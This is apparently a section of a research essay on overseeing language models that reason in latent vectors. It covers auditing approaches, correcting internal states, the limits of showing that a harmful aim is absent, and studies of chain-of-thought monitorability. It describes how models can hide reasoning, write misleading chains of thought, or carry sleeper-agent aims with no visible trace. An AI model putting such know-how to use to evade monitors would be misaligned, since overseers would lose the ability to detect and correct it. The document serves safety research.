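Researchers disagree about whether to look first for causes or for readable content. Aswal and colleagues would first test whether a model's latent thoughts affect its behaviour, then find the directions in which the effect is concentrated, and only then try to interpret those directions. They think that starting with a readable pattern risks "false interpretability", an apparent explanation built from content that doesn't affect the model's behaviour. They cite work by Agam Bhatia and colleagues in which the Jacobian lens suggested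 that a model was following a certain strategy, but interventions on the same directions did not support this.

People who audit models before release tend to work the other way round. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read the descriptions that their autoencoder produced, in which the model seemed fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. The word "vodka" in one prompt was probably not the cause, because the references to Russian appeared before that word and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced it with "champagne". They then looked for a cause in the training data and found malformed examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the responses in the original language.

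In this case, a reading was valuable because it helped the auditors decide where to look. They could then change the prompt and inspect the data, so they did not have to trust the reading. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also had automated auditing agents try to find out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model. Agents with the autoencoder did better than agents without it, and could succeed without seeing the training data that had caused the problem. Their success directly measures the autoencoder's usefulness, even though its descriptions contain many confabulated details.

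Much of this disagreement disappears once we specify what the auditor is trying to do. An auditor looking for ideas can reasonably start with readings, because a causal test needs a candidate and there are far too many states to test them all. An auditor who wants to report the cause of a behaviour has to meet the standard that Aswal and colleagues set, regardless of the order in which the work was done. Aswal and colleagues accept that influence on behaviour is necessary evidence of a mechanism but does not prove one, because interventions can disturb the network and their results can fit more than one explanation.

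A difference remains over alarms, because Aswal and colleagues also call for causal-first monitoring. Directions that drive behaviour are sensible places to put a monitor. But in the hierarchical reasoning models, researchers did not find any small part of the state that was both readable and important to the answer, so an alarm limited to such content might have had nothing to monitor. Supervisors would be foolish to ignore a signal that predicts cheating on new cases, even if it does not drive behaviour.

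### Correcting the reasoning

Supervisors who see a mistake in written reasoning can edit the text and let the model continue. To correct a mistake in vectors the same way, they need to know what a change will do.

1. To correct a model's reasoning is to change a state so that the later steps and the answer change as intended.
2. Counterfactual sensitivity measures whether changes to the state have their intended effects.
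3. So correction needs counterfactual sensitivity, on the kind of input that needs correcting.

The auditors' discovery about language switching suggests that supervisors can correct a model without editing its internal states. Developers can repair the bad training data, retrain the model and check whether the Russian answers stop. An uncertain reading of the states may be enough to lead them to the right cause in the data. Retraining is often the better remedy, but it corrects only future versions of the model, so it can't help when an agent is halfway through a task and about to act on a mistaken belief.

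An intervention can produce the right answer without correcting the model's reasoning. If a researcher activates a pathway that is normally dormant, the model may print 10 while the wrong sum remains in its usual place. That is enough if only the printed number matters, but a mistaken belief can affect many other things the model does. The swap of "Spanish" for "French" changed the language that Claude named but not the one it wrote in, so a supervisor who checked only the named language would have thought the swap complete. A supervisor who wants to correct the reasoning therefore needs to check several consequences of the changed content, along with some unrelated behaviour that should stay the same.

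The amount of change also matters for corrections. A correction fails if it overshoots, as swaps along learned directions often do. An alarm can still work despite an error in the strength of a signal, and so can an explanation that only has to identify which content mattered.

Some corrections delete content instead of replacing it. If supervisors want to stop the agent from using a password it has found, they need to test for causal necessity, meaning that the behaviour depends on the state they erase. If the agent has a spare copy of the password, like the spare copy in Version 2 of the addition network, it can still use the password after the erasure. This can happen even when inserting new content into the same state would change the agent's behaviour.

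On present evidence, models that reason in vectors fall furthest short of models that write when overseers try to correct their reasoning. In the twin test, answers nearly always followed transplanted written steps but followed transplanted latent thoughts for only a minority of pairs, even if part of that gap reflects models that got the twin wrong. Edits to an autoencoder's description changed Opus 4.6's rhyme about half the time. A method that works half the time is useful for research but too unreliable for stopping an agent in the middle of a harmful act.

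### Showing that a harmful aim is absent

So far, the supervisors have been interested in something that a decoder found. It is much harder to draw a conclusion from finding nothing.

1. A model lacks a harmful aim only if no such aim shapes its behaviour anywhere in its computation, in any form.
2. The tests of decodable content, causal dependence and counterfactual sensitivity examine only the states and content that a researcher has singled out.
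3. So they leave open what the rest of the computation contains.
4. So a claim of absence needs completeness, which none of these tests supplies.

One could object that this demands too much. Nobody inspects every molecule of a water supply before calling it safe, and a decoder with a good record of finding harmful aims should count for something when it finds none. Suppose that researchers try a decoder on 300 cases in which they know the aim is present, and it misses none of them. If its true miss rate is q, the probability of this result is (1 − q)³⁰⁰. Setting that equal to 0.05 gives

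q = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

At 95 per cent confidence, the miss rate is therefore no higher than about 1 per cent. Dividing 3 by the number of cases gives nearly the same bound, so the researchers would need about 30,000 cases without a miss to lower the bound to one in 10,000.

The 300 cases also have to be independent. If they are thirty variations on each of ten scenarios, and the decoder tends to succeed or fail on a whole scenario at once, the researchers effectively have closer to ten cases, and the bound on the miss rate rises to about 26 per cent. Even if the true miss rate is 1 per cent, the decoder has a 63 per cent chance of missing at least one of 100 bad cases.

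Most importantly, the bound holds only for cases like those tested. Researchers know that a model has the aim mainly when they have trained it to have it. An aim that arises by accident, or that a model has learned to hide, could take a form unlike any of the 300 cases, and the figure of 1 per cent would not apply to it. Statistical evidence of absence is still useful, but it covers only a familiar type of harmful aim.

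Two methods don't require a researcher to single out what to look for, but neither gives a full account of what an internal state contains. Verbalizers describe an activation without a list of things to look for, but their descriptions of Claude's activations left 20 to 40 per cent of the variance unaccounted for, and a small share of the variance can matter a great deal. Replacing an entire state covers everything in it but shows only that something there matters. Completeness scores for circuits don't solve the problem either, because they don't check whether anyone has read all the content.

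A more suitable test would be to rebuild the activations from the decoder's report alone and run the later layers on them. If the model behaved exactly as before, whatever the decoder left out had no influence on its behavior on those inputs. An exact match would be hard to achieve. Researchers would also have to check separately that the report is true, because false descriptions can rebuild an activation accurately too.

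Even a complete record of what the model computes on those inputs would not support a general claim that it has no harmful aim. Until its trigger appears, a sleeper agent's aim may exist only as a disposition in the weights, with no trace in any activation, so a complete record of every ordinary conversation could contain no sign of it. Showing that an aim is absent therefore requires recording everything the model computes on the inputs that might bring it out.

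OpenAI has begun to prepare such arguments for its training runs. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, describes a safety case as a comprehensive, structured, evidence-based argument about risk, like those used in other safety-critical industries. OpenAI calls such cases an aspiration and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be difficult. A reading of a model's internal state that shows no sign of a harmful aim could be one piece of evidence in a safety case, alongside limits on what the model can do, but it would not be enough on its own.

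### Reasoning too long to hide

One way to argue that a model has no harmful plan, without reading everything, is to show that such a plan would take more reasoning than the model can do out of sight. Some of that reasoning would then have to appear where supervisors can read it.

Korbak and colleagues made this argument for models that write. They distinguish a model's propensity to think out loud, which it might lose, from its need to do so. An ordinary transformer's depth limits how many dependent steps it can take without writing, so any long enough series of them has to go through the text. By default, models use words much as people do, because they learned from human writing. If the most dangerous acts need long planning, a model shouldn't be able to plan them without leaving readable traces.

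According to Bürger and colleagues, Scott Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025 that written reasoning becomes monitorable when a task requires it. Earlier studies had found that models left out the hint or bias that had determined their answer. The models in those studies didn't need the written reasoning, so it could have been a justification of an answer they had already computed.

Korbak and colleagues leave open whether the worst harms all require difficult reasoning, particularly as people hand AI systems more high-stakes tasks, where a single bad action might be enough. A model may also write out some of its reasoning while the incriminating part stays in its activations. When a model can do a task without writing out its reasoning, harmless-looking text is not strong evidence of safety.

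Bürger and colleagues have since found the kind of gap that this allows. They gave Qwen3-8B thyroid patients' records, each with 22 entries, and asked it to choose among ten conditions. To ensure the reasoning was necessary, they kept only cases in which the model had less than a 1 per cent chance of giving the correct diagnosis without reasoning first. In these cases, the patient's sex influenced at least 19 per cent of the correct answers, and an entry called "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24 per cent. The model almost never mentioned either as a reason in its written reasoning.

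The model might have needed the written reasoning for other parts of the diagnosis and added the effect of the patient's sex at the end, in a single forward pass. To check, the researchers took reasoning that the model had written without the entry for sex and stopped it where the model had settled on an answer. They then inserted the entry while keeping the internal state of the reasoning fixed. This produced only about 7 per cent of the entry's total effect, and about 14 per cent for the query on thyroxine. Most of the influence must therefore have worked through the written reasoning, presumably by shifting many steps slightly without appearing as a separate step.

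These were medical facts, not harmful aims, and the largest model in the study had 31 billion parameters. Bürger and colleagues still expect monitoring to work when a model has to devote many consecutive forward passes to what the monitor is looking for, as probably happened in the experiments by Emmons and colleagues. That seems plausible for a detailed plan to sabotage a project, but it is less reassuring about a mild bias towards the model's own interests, which could skew a long chain of reasoning in the same way as the patient's sex.

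For a latent reasoning model, the argument from necessity fails at an earlier point. Each latent thought adds another pass through the layers before the model writes a token, so the model can form much longer plans without writing them down. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes a way to measure this unwritten serial computation, as a proxy for how much step-by-step reasoning a model can do without putting it into words, so that companies can report it for their designs. A weaker version of the argument still holds, since a long plan would have to pass through the latent thoughts, and supervisors would know where to look. But the latent thoughts aren't readable words, and nothing in Coconut's training gives its vectors the human meanings that a written chain gets from human text.

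### What erodes monitorability

Even models that write out their reasoning are becoming harder to monitor. OpenAI's lifecycle study of November 2026, by Pachocki and colleagues, tracked across the stages of a model's development how well it reasons without a chain of thought and how well it can control what its chain of thought contains. Either ability can weaken a monitor, because the first lets a model leave its reasoning out of the text and the second lets it make the text misleading.

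Different stages of development affected the two properties. Lower perplexity and some architectural changes strengthened the first, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could strengthen the second. Pachocki and colleagues call both properties imperfect proxies for monitorability, but conclude that together they suggest models become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent.

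The result on control differs from what OpenAI reported in March. OpenAI then described models' reasoning as generally interpretable and easy to monitor, and found that models had little control over it, and less after more post-training. The later finding doesn't strictly contradict this, since reinforcement learning may not affect every model the same way, but it removes a reason for optimism. The AI Security Institute reported on 2 December that, in its own pre-release tests, it also found several of the properties that monitorability depends on to be weakening.

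OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025) found that reading a model's reasoning can be far more effective for monitoring than watching only its actions and outputs, and that longer reasoning helps. A trend towards shorter traces, like the one reported for Astra, therefore makes monitoring less effective. draganover wants every frontier laboratory to publish how its models' ability to work without a chain of thought changes as they get better at predicting text.

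Developers may be able to recover some of the monitorability they lose. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards a model when its chain of thought is informative about its output. This stage uses neither labels nor a monitor, so the model doesn't learn to satisfy a particular monitor. It improved monitorability in all three of the tested models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, one through compression, one through training against a monitor and one through training on synthetic documents. In models without such damage, it also helped monitors and probes predict unsafe responses. As the example of encrypted messages showed, a chain of thought can have high mutual information with the output even if no one can understand it, so the improvement in actual monitoring is more persuasive than a gain in mutual information alone.

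### One vector or many words

The forum post *Latent reasoning models might be a good thing* argues that vectors might be easier to read than written reasoning if it is going to become unreadable anyway, although the post's author considers the main claim about 80 per cent likely to be false. The post predicts that very capable models will come to use words in ways that people can't follow. A supervisor would then have to work out the meaning of many tokens that all influence one another. But a latent thought packs a whole thought into one vector, which a good decoder might translate without having to interpret others alongside it. The post adds that training a model to write pleasing answers can also affect its written reasoning, because the same weights produce both, and that latent thoughts may escape this because they look so different from written answers.

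A commenter on another post, *Worries about latent reasoning in LLMs*, suggests another advantage of letting a model pass vectors forward. The model might need fewer layers and be smaller, so it would do less hidden computation between steps. The reply was that interpretability research seems unlikely to give very complete answers about what happens in models at all.

The weak point, as the first post's author partly concedes, is the assumption that one can interpret a thought in isolation. Latent thoughts attend to each other just as tokens do, and a value can be split between two of them, like the sum in Version 3. Packing more information into each vector also makes it harder to tell which part of the vector affected the result. The intermediate results that researchers found in CODI's thoughts are more encouraging, but they may depend on its training on written solutions.

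Making internal states easier to read would also help some kinds of oversight more than others. A single vector per thought is a convenient input for a probe, so alarms might well improve and need less compute. An explanation would still need interventions, though a short sequence of thoughts would reduce the number of places to intervene. The number of vectors hardly matters for a claim that the model lacks some aim, because an aim can go unnoticed in six vectors with a fifth of their content unread as easily as in six thousand words.
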